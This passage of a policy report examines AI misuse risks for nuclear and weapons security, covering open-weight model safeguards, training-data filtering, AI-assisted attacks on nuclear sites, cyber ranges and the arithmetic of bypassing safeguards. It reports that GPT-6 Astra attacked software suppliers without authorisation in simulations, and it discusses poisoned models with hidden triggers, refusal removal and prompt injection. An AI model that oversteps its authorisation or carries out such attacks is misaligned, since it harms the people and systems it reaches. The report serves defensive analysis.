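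Supporters also argue that open-weight models help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts such models for download, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

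Both can cite evidence, but recent results favour Papadatos on speed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. The argument from defence is also weaker for missiles than for software, because a hospital can use a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems, while a city has no equivalent fix against a warhead.

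### What developers can do before release

The most promising protection for a model whose weights will be published is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), training several models from scratch with and without documents on subjects related to biological weapons. The models trained without those documents knew much less about the subjects and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

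The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text across 10,000 steps, but the models still substantially resisted relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

These models had 6.9 billion parameters, while one of Alibaba's recent Qwen models has 397 billion, and larger models may be better at working out what the filter removed. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, and a state with its own weapons library could easily supply it. A developer could also undo its own filtering by training its model on another model's answers.

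Filtering training data works better for some weapons than others. It could remove documents about nuclear explosives without much loss, since few honest users need them. But missile guidance depends on the same control engineering as civilian drones and aircraft, and a model trained without it would be a poor engineering assistant. The drone tests measured this kind of general skill, which filtering is unlikely to remove from a model that people want to use.

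Developers can also try to train a model so that its refusals survive retraining. Several teams have reported success, but Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to the retraining procedure could defeat such defences. Passing a test against one method of removing refusals gives little assurance, because anyone who downloads the model can try as many methods as they like in private.

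Staged release means offering the model as an online service first and publishing the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, launching it on 16 July and planning to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing institutes used that gap for a preliminary assessment, but it covered only hacking, and 11 days is a short time to look for dangerous abilities. Testing before publication also does little good unless someone can act on a bad result. Neither institute could order a Chinese company to keep its weights private, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not so far cover open models.

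With a longer first stage, a developer would learn more about how people misuse its model. But it could observe only people willing to use a monitored service, and a weapons programme could wait to download the model.

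## AI and attacks on nuclear facilities and forces

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it to study a nuclear site without an AI company seeing the questions, so the people who guard such sites have to plan for attackers who already have AI. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research organisation, brought AI developers and nuclear security experts together to work out what that would involve. They held two online meetings, in July and October, and consulted other experts in between.

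### Why the experts studied sites instead of bombs

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara 2025) reported on the project for the VCDNP. The participants set weapon design aside because judging a model's help with it requires nuclear expertise and classified information. Anthropic built its classifier with the NNSA for the same reason. The participants could discuss guards, locks and computer networks without discussing how a weapon works.

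Case Lackner and Kara also think that a group without state help might be able to build a crude device from public information. If so, refusing to answer its design questions would come too late to stop it, and the best remaining chance would be to keep it away from fissile material.

The project concentrated on theft of Category I nuclear material and on sabotage that releases enough radiation to harm people outside the site. Category I, as defined by an international convention, includes 2 kg or more of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing at least 5 kg of uranium-235.

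That scope left out the strong radioactive sources that hospitals and factories use. These cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but they can contaminate an area, and their owners usually guard them less well. The findings therefore apply to the best-protected targets and may understate how much AI would help attackers against less protected ones.

### Where AI would help an attacker most

Case Lackner and Kara divide an attack into choosing a target, planning and building skills, and carrying it out. The experts generally agreed that AI would help most with choosing a target and planning the attack, which depend on gathering and interpreting information.

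Civilian nuclear operators publish a great deal of information about their plants in licence applications, environmental studies and court cases. Most attackers could not read it all or make sense of it. An AI model could combine it, guess at what officials had blacked out, and fill gaps with information on other plants of the same design. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this openness was less risky when people had to request documents and go through them by hand. The experts mostly expected AI to help attackers pick weaker targets and plan faster, and did not expect entirely new kinds of attack.

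Some of those consulted doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. The consultations could not settle this because they were a survey of opinion and included no tests. Researchers could test it without using secrets by inventing a plant, writing its public documents, and comparing what teams with and without AI work out about its defences. The Frontier Model Forum lists evaluations that avoid classified information among its possible next steps. Outsiders may see little of these evaluations, because the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* publishes material only after experts have reviewed it.

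AI could also help someone break into a site's computers to learn how guards protect it, switch off sensors before a physical attack, or feed false readings to staff. Stuxnet, the best-known cyberattack on a nuclear facility, did not use AI. The program, which researchers discovered in 2010 and most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings. Its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and AI might make that kind of knowledge easier to piece together.

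Employees can let an attacker past barriers that would otherwise stop them. An attacker can use a model to write convincing personal messages to many employees at once, either to extract information or to find someone willing to help. Attackers could also use AI to pose as a trusted supplier. In 2014 someone at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium drained the oil from a turbine, which shut down a reactor for months. The sabotage released no radiation, and investigators have never publicly identified the culprit.

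The experts expected less from AI during the attack itself, because at the highest-risk sites somebody would probably still have to get in.

An attacker could ask for much of this help without mentioning a nuclear weapon. A request to summarise a planning application, for example, contains nothing that a filter for weapons development would look for. The Forum adds that filtering is easier in biology and chemistry, because some knowledge in those fields is dangerous by itself.

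### Why the burden falls on the nuclear side

Case Lackner and Kara conclude that AI developers and the nuclear security community share responsibility for preventing AI-assisted attacks, but that most of it will fall to the nuclear security community. Developers can train models not to reconstruct a plant's hidden layout, but they cannot foresee every misuse against sites that differ widely and have secret defences. Attackers can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, and some developers may never add any.

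The Forum represents AI companies and paid for the workshops, so its members benefit from a conclusion that someone else should do most of the work. Case Lackner and Kara describe their research as independent, and their point about open-weight models is sound regardless of who paid for the workshops. But it does not excuse the developers of closed models, which are still the most capable.

The first of their two recommendations is regular informal contact between AI developers and nuclear security experts, because few people understand both fields. Civil society groups could host meetings where participants agree not to reveal who said what, which would make it easier to share sensitive information.

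They also recommend security measures that adapt as AI changes, instead of a fixed checklist. They suggest that governments and operators start by controlling data about their sites, analysing physical and computer security together, strengthening cyber defences, checking suppliers, and preparing staff for AI-written deception.

Controlling data will be difficult because the public has good reasons to see it and nobody can recall documents that are already online. People who live near a planned reactor, for example, need to know its risks. Operators could run current models on their own published documents to see what an attacker might learn from them, then change any security arrangements they reveal.

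### AI on simulated industrial networks

Recent progress in AI hacking shows how quickly a checklist could go out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's previous estimate was every 8 months, and the two newest models were ahead of both trends. AISI does not offer these trends as forecasts, but if one of them continued through a three-year upgrade of a plant's network, the tasks models could complete that reliably would become about 20 times longer at the slower rate and 200 times longer at the faster one.

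AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One, The Last Ones, simulates the 32-step attack on a company network that AISI used to compare open-weight and closed models. The other, Cooling Tower, more closely resembles a nuclear plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the type of computer system that runs pumps and valves.

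The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary IT sections, so its failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment. No model had yet completed Cooling Tower when AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

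The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate on Cooling Tower is wide, from about 7% to 65%, because there were only ten attempts. AISI also thinks that models would do better if they could generate more than its limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

TechInformed reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in only one of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* quotes AISI's judgement that the model can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

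### How a guarded site differs from a test range

A nuclear site should be larger and better defended than AISI's ranges, which had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network. At a nuclear plant, an attacker would first have to find a way in, and operators often isolate critical control systems from outside networks. Some protections do not depend on computers. In many reactors, the control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction if their magnets lose power, although the core still needs cooling afterwards. Stealing uranium from a vault would also require physically removing it, which a cyberattack alone cannot do.

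Alarms matter because an attacker on a test range can fail and try again. Suppose each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding and a chance *d* of getting the attacker caught and locked out, and that otherwise the attacker can retry. The chance of eventual success is

*s* / (*s* + *d*).

If the chance that a single attempt succeeds, *s*, is 0.3, as in Cooling Tower, and nobody is watching, a persistent attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If defenders catch the attacker in 60% of attempts (an invented figure), the chance of eventual success falls to a third. If stronger protection also cuts *s* to 0.03, it falls to about 5%.

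AI attackers may be fairly easy to catch for now. In the *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests, AI agents often missed hidden ways in, failed multi-step attacks, and triggered honeypots (decoy systems that defenders set up to expose intruders). They also left warning signs when they faced active defences. Models may get better at hiding, and AISI plans to build ranges with monitoring and live defenders, which would show whether the models do improve.

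According to Adaptive Security, a security vendor, five US agencies, including the NSA and the Department of Energy, have warned that people are using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens S7 controllers. These small computers run machinery in factories, power plants and water systems, and Stuxnet attacked the same family. The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance, which is far short of sabotaging a nuclear plant.

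### Tampering with AI inside nuclear forces

An attacker who deceived a nuclear-armed state into using its weapons would need no nuclear material. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, describes in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) how governments are adding AI to nuclear and related systems to speed up decisions and improve warning and targeting. It warns that this also creates new vulnerabilities.

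An attacker could tamper with such a system's training data or inputs. Poisoned training data can make a model behave normally until it receives a trigger the attacker has chosen, so ordinary tests may miss the problem. Work by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 suggested that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. An attacker who gained access to the model itself could alter its weights.

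Attackers could also reach nuclear forces through their suppliers, because private companies develop most advanced AI and the armed forces do not control everyone who works on it. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had attacked software suppliers without authorisation in simulations, and more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The simulations did not involve nuclear forces, but they suggest that current AI can carry out attacks through suppliers.

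The people who run nuclear forces are targets too. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Some worried that attackers could use AI to identify nuclear personnel from phone and app data, then deceive, distract or blackmail many of them at once. Security clearances screen out people who are already unreliable but do little to protect reliable people from manipulation.

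### Why a human in charge is not enough

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keeping that promise would prevent a machine from launching weapons by itself, but the person deciding would still rely on information that an attacker may have corrupted. Several experts in Shaw and colleagues' study feared "good decisions based on bad information." False reports of an attack might provoke retaliation, or unfounded doubts might lead a president to disbelieve a real warning. One expert thought that a polished AI briefing could convince a president that staff had already checked its contents.

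Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. He doubted the warning partly because it showed only five missiles, far fewer than he would have expected in a real attack. Someone faking an attack today would try to make it look more plausible. The Irregular Warfare Center warns that military AI is shortening the time between detection and decision, which leaves less time for doubts like Petrov's.

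Human judgement works best when it can draw on independent sources. The American warning system checks satellites that detect a missile's heat against radars on the ground. Suppose each has a chance *p* of a false alarm in a given period. Reliability engineers use a number *β* for the share of failures that affect both systems at once, which gives

*P*(both wrong) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and the systems are fully independent (*β* = 0), both will be wrong 1 time in a million. If *β* is 0.1, both will be wrong about 1 time in 10,000, or 100 times as often. Running the satellite and radar data through the same AI model raises *β*. An officer who then checks the satellites against the radars may see the same error in both and mistake it for confirmation. A human in charge is still valuable, but needs at least one source of information that the attacker has not reached.

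### What a fail-safe review would check

NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* proposes that every nuclear-armed state regularly examine its weapon systems for anything that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. Existing fail-safe measures include coded locks on weapons and a rule that no one can launch or detonate a weapon alone.

*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) reports that the United States is the only country known to have carried out comprehensive reviews. An independent commission completed the first in 1992, and the Navy later added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines. The commission worked in a calmer period, when the threat of a massive surprise attack had virtually disappeared, according to NTI's (2026) summary of its report.

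Congress ordered another review in 2022. NTI, which worked with Congress on the mandate, says that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing, although Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results. The public cannot tell how thoroughly the review examined AI.

NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) identifies assumptions from earlier reviews that may no longer be valid: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test new technology. If so, reviewers would first have to find out where AI is used, including in intelligence analysis and planning. They could then trace each system's data and suppliers, try to deceive it, and check whether officers can still do their jobs with it switched off.

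A review is one of the easier reforms to start because a government can carry it out without a treaty or a rival's consent. NTI lists workshops it has held with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan, but none with those from Russia, Israel or North Korea. Secrecy would also allow a government to ignore its reviewers without the public knowing.

The two American reviews were 30 years apart, which is far too long a gap for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends that US defence agencies and the NNSA write a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear command that they could apply to each new system.

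### Denying the tool or hardening the target

Model safeguards, chip controls and protected weights are meant to keep attackers from using AI. Hardening the target means strengthening a site or system so that an attack fails even if the attacker has help from AI. For example, guards can stop a theft if they arrive before the thieves get through the remaining barriers. Suppose the barriers hold for 12 minutes after the alarm and the guards need 8 minutes to arrive. A plan that saves the thieves 3 minutes would still fail, whether it came from Claude, Kimi K3 or a former employee.

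Hardening a site can also reduce the risk below what it was before AI. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with it. Denying the attacker AI can at best bring the chance back to 1%. Hardening that stops two thirds of otherwise successful attacks also brings the 3% down to 1%, and it cuts the chance for an attacker without AI to about 0.3%.

However, every site needs hardening, and more than 400 power reactors operate around the world. Even rich countries make basic security mistakes. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. Some cameras were broken, and guards had grown used to false alarms. The activists had no AI, but repairing the cameras would have helped against any intruder, with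 or without it.

Hardening nuclear sites doesn't stop a government that already owns the material. North Korea's guards protect its weapons programme, so outsiders who want to keep AI from helping that programme have to deny it the models and chips. Against an armed group, hardening deserves most of the money, but denial can still give site operators some warning. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months in hacking, so operators can use what the best closed models can do today to judge what any attacker may soon be able to download. Those months are enough time to fix software or retrain staff, but probably not to rebuild a vault.

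## Whether a near-total safeguard is feasible

Guarding a vault and keeping AI from an attacker both reduce risk, but neither would stop practically every attempt by a determined actor. The other safeguards that governments and companies have tried or proposed also fall short, though each fails against different people and has different drawbacks.

### Seven cases compared

| Case | Route of capture | Actor stopped | Actor not stopped | Can anyone reverse the failure? | Main cost |
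|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Smuggled chips | Groups trying to train a leading model | Anyone running a finished model on a few chips | Partly, if officials can find or disable the chips | Inspections and reporting for honest buyers |
| Nuclear conversation filter | Online accounts | People who ask openly about weapons | People whose requests look like ordinary engineering | The company can close the account but not take back answers | Privacy and false alarms |
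| Refusals and bans in the Yemen case | Disguised requests through online accounts | Users who cannot hide their purpose | The missile cell, which kept its code and simulator | Not for work already saved | Scrutiny of ordinary engineering |
| Security for model weights | Theft | Criminals, terrorists and most insiders | Leading states | No | Slower research |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign use of online accounts | All foreign customers, for up to 18 days | Anyone content with another model | The company can cut off access but not take back answers | Lost service, including for allies and defenders |
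| Safeguards on open-weight models | Download or distillation | Users who cannot supply the missing knowledge | States with their own data and engineers | No | Weaker models for honest researchers |
| Hardening nuclear sites | Any, since the attacker may already have AI | Armed groups without fissile material | States that own the material | Sometimes, if police recover the material | Guards and upgrades at every site |

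Nearly all of these safeguards work best against people with little money, skill or patience, and worst against states. The export order is a partial exception because it shut out every customer, but a foreign intelligence service could still turn to another model. In every case, honest users bear much of the burden because they far outnumber hostile ones.

The cases differ most in what a developer can do after a failure. It can close a false account and prevent further answers, so it can tolerate some failures if it notices them quickly. It cannot take back weights once they are stolen or published, so a safeguard against losing them needs a much higher success rate.

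Nobody knows the real success rate of any of these measures. Anthropic tested its nuclear classifier on a few hundred artificial prompts, and RAND's security levels rest on expert judgement. Bengio and colleagues say that evidence on how well safeguards work in real use is limited and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose. But it is possible to work out how high the rate would have to be.

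### How persistence defeats a 99% safeguard

Suppose a safeguard blocks each attempt with probability *b*, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it blocks all of *n* attempts is

*b*ⁿ.

If *b* is 0.99 and an actor tries 500 times, the chance of blocking every attempt is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For a 95% chance of blocking all 500, *b* would have to be about 0.9999, which means one failure in 10,000 attempts instead of one in 100. Five hundred attempts is few for an organisation, since one laboratory that was copying Claude sent more than 12,000 test requests.

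The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If those attempts were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success, and at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that a model reads, so the figure may be different for weapons requests.

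A developer would also struggle to prove that it had reached 99.99%. Testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a success to support that claim at the usual 95% confidence level. Those attempts would have to resemble those of a real weapons programme, which would have strong reason to try methods the testers had not.

This arithmetic needs two corrections. It assumes that one success is enough, and it treats the safeguard as a single barrier.

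A weapons programme usually needs many answers, but a filter that blocks some of them may not stop it, because the programme can retry or look elsewhere. Suppose it needs 20 separate pieces of help and gets each with probability 0.9. Without retries, it gets all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If it can retry each blocked request once, with the same chance of success, it gets each piece with probability 0.99 and all 20 about 82% of the time. Even without retries, it would get 18 of the 20 on average, and could look for the other two in a textbook, from an engineer or from another model.

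An added layer helps only to the extent that it stops attempts the other layers miss. Two layers that each stop 90% of attempts let through 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attempts. Four such layers with independent failures would let through 0.01%, which just meets the 99.99% standard. If each layer after the first instead missed half of the attempts that got past the earlier ones, the four would let through 1.25% (0.1 × 0.5³), or 125 times as many.

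Two classifiers trained on similar examples will probably miss similar harmful requests. An identity check fails for different reasons, such as a stolen passport, so a developer that already has a good classifier will usually gain more from checking identities than from adding another classifier.

### How well current safeguards work

GovAI's August 2026 review of current safeguards covers extreme misuse by non-state actors, so even a favourable assessment would not show that those safeguards could stop a government.

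Filtering has the most lasting effect on what a model knows, although *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse alignment techniques, also notes that someone can supply the missing information later. Filtering removes useful knowledge too. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who worked on the *Deep Ignorance* filtering experiments, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

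Refusal training keeps the knowledge in the model and teaches it when not to use it. Casper says the best versions usually take more than a million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of automated searching for weaknesses and training against them. At an assumed $3 an hour, a million hours would cost $3 million, which a leading company can easily afford but a small one may not be able to. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) calls it an open question whether methods that train a model to behave safely can reliably overcome their problems with robustness.

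Casper is more confident about monitoring. He thinks good monitors that check a user's requests as well as the model's replies and actions would miss very few harmful actions. This is more plausible for virology, where the subject is often clear from the request, than for missile software or procurement.

Access control does not depend on what a request looks like, but it fails if a trusted user shares access or a supplier's systems are insecure.

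*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that the cost of defeating these safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between developers. Two leading models did not fail in its tests, but this does not prove that they are secure. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* notes that 12 companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but that implementation can be mixed and is hard for outsiders to verify.

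### Where the Belfer Center expects failure

The Belfer Center's paper is a "pre-mortem," an exercise in which people imagine that a disaster has happened and work out what caused it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major terrorist attack that uses AI for cyber, biological or chemical harm. Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

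Casper expects the attack to involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. He thinks a developer that uses every available safeguard on a closed model can make it very, though not perfectly, secure against consistent misuse. Users often strip the safeguards from open-weight models and publish the altered copies, and Casper says about 15,000 of these are publicly available on Hugging Face.

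He also expects dangerous abilities to spread. In October 2026 he predicted that an open-weight model might match the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. He considers an eventual attack inevitable and thinks policy should aim to make such attacks rarer and easier to endure.

If Casper is right, improving the worst safeguards in the industry would do more good than adding another layer to the best, because a terrorist can switch to a less protected model.

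These predictions are more useful than a general warning because an attack that used a well-protected closed model would count against them. But they concern terrorists, and a leading state might think a model worth stealing even if a terrorist would give up on it.

### Holding a few models very closely

Some people think near-total protection is possible for a few models that companies keep isolated and off the market, as in the plans for SL5. This is statistically sound, because having fewer users means there are fewer chances for something to go wrong.

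Suppose each person with access to an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaking it, through bribery, blackmail or carelessness. With 50 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. With 5,000 people, it is more than 99%. Requiring two people to always be present should reduce the risk, because a dishonest employee would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

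The same example shows how hard it is to meet a near-total standard. Even with only 50 people, the chance of a leak over three years would be about 14%. These risks are invented, and vetting might make the real ones much smaller, but an employer has no good way to measure them. Even a company that had found no leaks in ten years could not be sure that none had occurred.

The most relevant example is discouraging, since outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had restricted it to a small group of companies. Supporters of keeping models closely held can fairly reply that Mythos Preview was never isolated, because several large organisations could use it over the internet. But a model that can be used only inside one building is of little value to the hospitals and power companies that want help with their defences.

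Leading states might also already have the weights. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing them from American companies. Nobody has publicly confirmed this suspicion, but it matters for timing, because an isolated network cannot protect weights that were stolen before it was built.

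Even perfect secrecy would not stop other developers from developing the same ability. The optimists' position is therefore reasonable for a particular model over a limited period, perhaps while its developer tests it or warns the makers of vulnerable software, but much weaker as a plan for keeping an ability from hostile states indefinitely.

### Raising the cost of each attempt

On a more modest view, layered safeguards can only delay hostile actors and make success harder. David Reis of the security company Alice told The National that experimenting with advanced AI is so cheap that attackers lose little by trying repeatedly. In the same article, Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, doubted that AI companies had any plausible way to regain control once a user has extracted what they wanted.

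Identity checks and bans can change that calculation. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the account banned, and otherwise the user can try again. Each account then has about a 9% chance of producing a success before it is banned. An actor would need 11 accounts on average, which would cost $550 at a hypothetical price of $50 each. If better filters cut the success rate to 0.01%, the actor would need about 1,000 accounts, costing $50,000. That would deter most lone actors, but it would be a trivial expense for most governments.

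The Yemeni case fits this view. Bengio and colleagues similarly find safeguards in general useful but not reliable in every context. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), they also say it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.

Safeguards that raise an attacker's costs and slow them down can be enough to prevent an attack. Many attackers have little money and limited time before the police find them, so a long enough delay would stop them. The same safeguard can therefore stop nearly all attackers of one kind while barely hindering another, and a single success rate for everyone would hide this difference.

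Safeguards can also become easier and cheaper to bypass. Resellers lower the price of accounts, and an actor who learns a reliable technique can share it, so that the next user succeeds at the first attempt. Keeping safeguards difficult to bypass would require developers to find and close gaps at least as fast as attackers spread them. For any model on public sale, the evidence supports this second position better than the first, but it gives no assurance that bypassing safeguards will remain as difficult or expensive as it is today.

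### Guarding materials instead of denying AI

Sceptics argue that efforts to deny AI to would-be nuclear powers are misdirected because these states lack fissile material far more than advice. The history of terrorism lends this some support. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites United Nations and European work on the obstacles facing non-state groups, which need controlled substances and suitable facilities as well as expertise. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recalls that American officials feared terrorists with weapons of mass destruction after the attacks of September 2001, but the terrorists managed only crude weapons that killed few people. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* adds that many predicted AI threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists tend to prefer cheap, reliable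 technology.

Officials who warn about AI sometimes overlook the need for nuclear material. After a demonstration by the Department of Homeland Security, Representative Gabe Evans said that models without safeguards had answered when asked how to make a nuclear bomb, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. But a model can give a confident answer that is wrong, and even a correct answer would not supply a terrorist group with uranium.

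This is a strong argument about nuclear terrorism, but it fails for states such as North Korea that already have the material, and it does not extend to other weapons. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* found, through interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, that the group had used leading AI models to study failed attacks and make its weapons more effective. It also cites a November 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. The interviews rely on memory, and a plan that investigators consider viable may still fail. But explosives and captured weapons are much easier to get than plutonium, so advice is more likely to make a difference. Chatbots are also cheap and easy to use,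 so terrorists' preference for simple technology is now a reason to expect them to use AI.

Fissile material is not a barrier to every weapon of mass destruction, and pathogens may be the clearest exception. *History of Hype* argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let terrorists create pathogens that earlier groups could not, though this remains a prediction. The sceptics are right about the order of priorities for nuclear terrorism, but governments still cannot ignore access to AI.

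### What delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how much the actor needs AI in the meantime. If *D* is the length of the delay and AI would make the work *a* times as fast, the programme finishes later by

*D*(1 − 1/*a*).

Suppose AI would let a ten-year missile programme work 25% faster and finish in eight years. Denying the programme AI for its first six months would delay it by only 0.5 × (1 − 1/1.25), or 0.1 years (about five weeks), because the engineers would keep working without AI. If they could make no progress without it, the delay would be the full six months.

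Software is different because much of the danger comes before defenders have fixed the flaws. If repairs take three months, keeping a new hacking ability from attackers for six months could give defenders enough time to finish them. Casper expects the spread of such abilities to be a shock to cybersecurity but does not claim the disruption will be permanent.

Defenders also have to use the time. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, is about slowing AI research, but some of its suggestions also apply to capture. It recommends that governments develop technology to help society withstand AI-driven disruption, and ways to verify agreements between countries that do not trust each other. Developing those verification methods could take years, so a few months' lead over open-weight models would not be enough unless the work had already begun.

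Delaying a state's weapons programme can occasionally prevent the state from getting the weapons, because a programme that is still unfinished when the government changes, as in Argentina and Brazil, is easier to abandon. Nobody can plan on this, but it is a reason to value even small delays.

### What near-total protection would cost

To catch practically every weapons project, a developer would have to monitor all its traffic, link conversations held months apart and verify its users' identities. That would mean keeping records of medical worries, legal problems and business plans from millions of people with no interest in weapons. Intelligence agencies and criminals would have good reason to steal those records.

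Doing too little could also reduce people's privacy. Breaking Defense warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead the government to impose data collection, surveillance and restrictions on distributing models. A moderate system introduced calmly, with limits on what the company can keep, would probably be less intrusive than one legislators wrote in the week after an attack.

*Position* argues that the techniques developers use to make models safe can also be used for censorship. A government that can require a company to remove weapons research from training data could use the same procedure to remove accounts of a massacre. Nothing in the filter itself limits what it can be used to remove, so any protection against this has to come from the law and from people outside the government who can see what the filter removes.

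Small error rates add up over many questions, which would hurt legitimate nuclear scientists much as it hurts developers. Suppose a reactor engineer asks 500 honest questions a year and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them. If the errors are independent, the engineer has a 99.3% chance of at least one false alarm that year and a 96% chance of two or more. Casper recommends user monitoring and shadow banning, which restricts users without telling them, for people who ask more than one or two questions about biological hazards. A similar rule for nuclear subjects would soon restrict nearly every reactor engineer who relied on the model.

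Lists of vetted users could spare many of those engineers. Participants at a workshop in Singapore discussed such lists for biology, according to Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation that helped run it. Approved researchers would be able to use models with knowledge that the public versions lack. University departments and reactor operators could probably get approval easily. A student or an independent critic of nuclear safety would find it harder, though both have good reasons to ask how a reactor can fail.

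Foreign users would probably lose the most. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members give up nuclear weapons in return for access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. A country that has complied could reasonably object if its engineers lost the best tools for designing and running reactors. A rule based on nationality would also exclude some inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency, who come from many countries and need to understand how someone might hide a weapons programme.

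In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees American officials already moving towards access for selected partners and a larger role for intelligence agencies in AI policy. He accepts that the security risks are real and expects tighter control, but wants some of that power to be shared. Allied governments could, for example, help decide who qualifies as a trusted user. The list of trusted users would then take longer to agree on, but would be harder for Washington to use as leverage.

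Exclusion also creates a security risk. A foreign university that loses access to Claude can download Kimi K3, and after that no AI company will see its questions.
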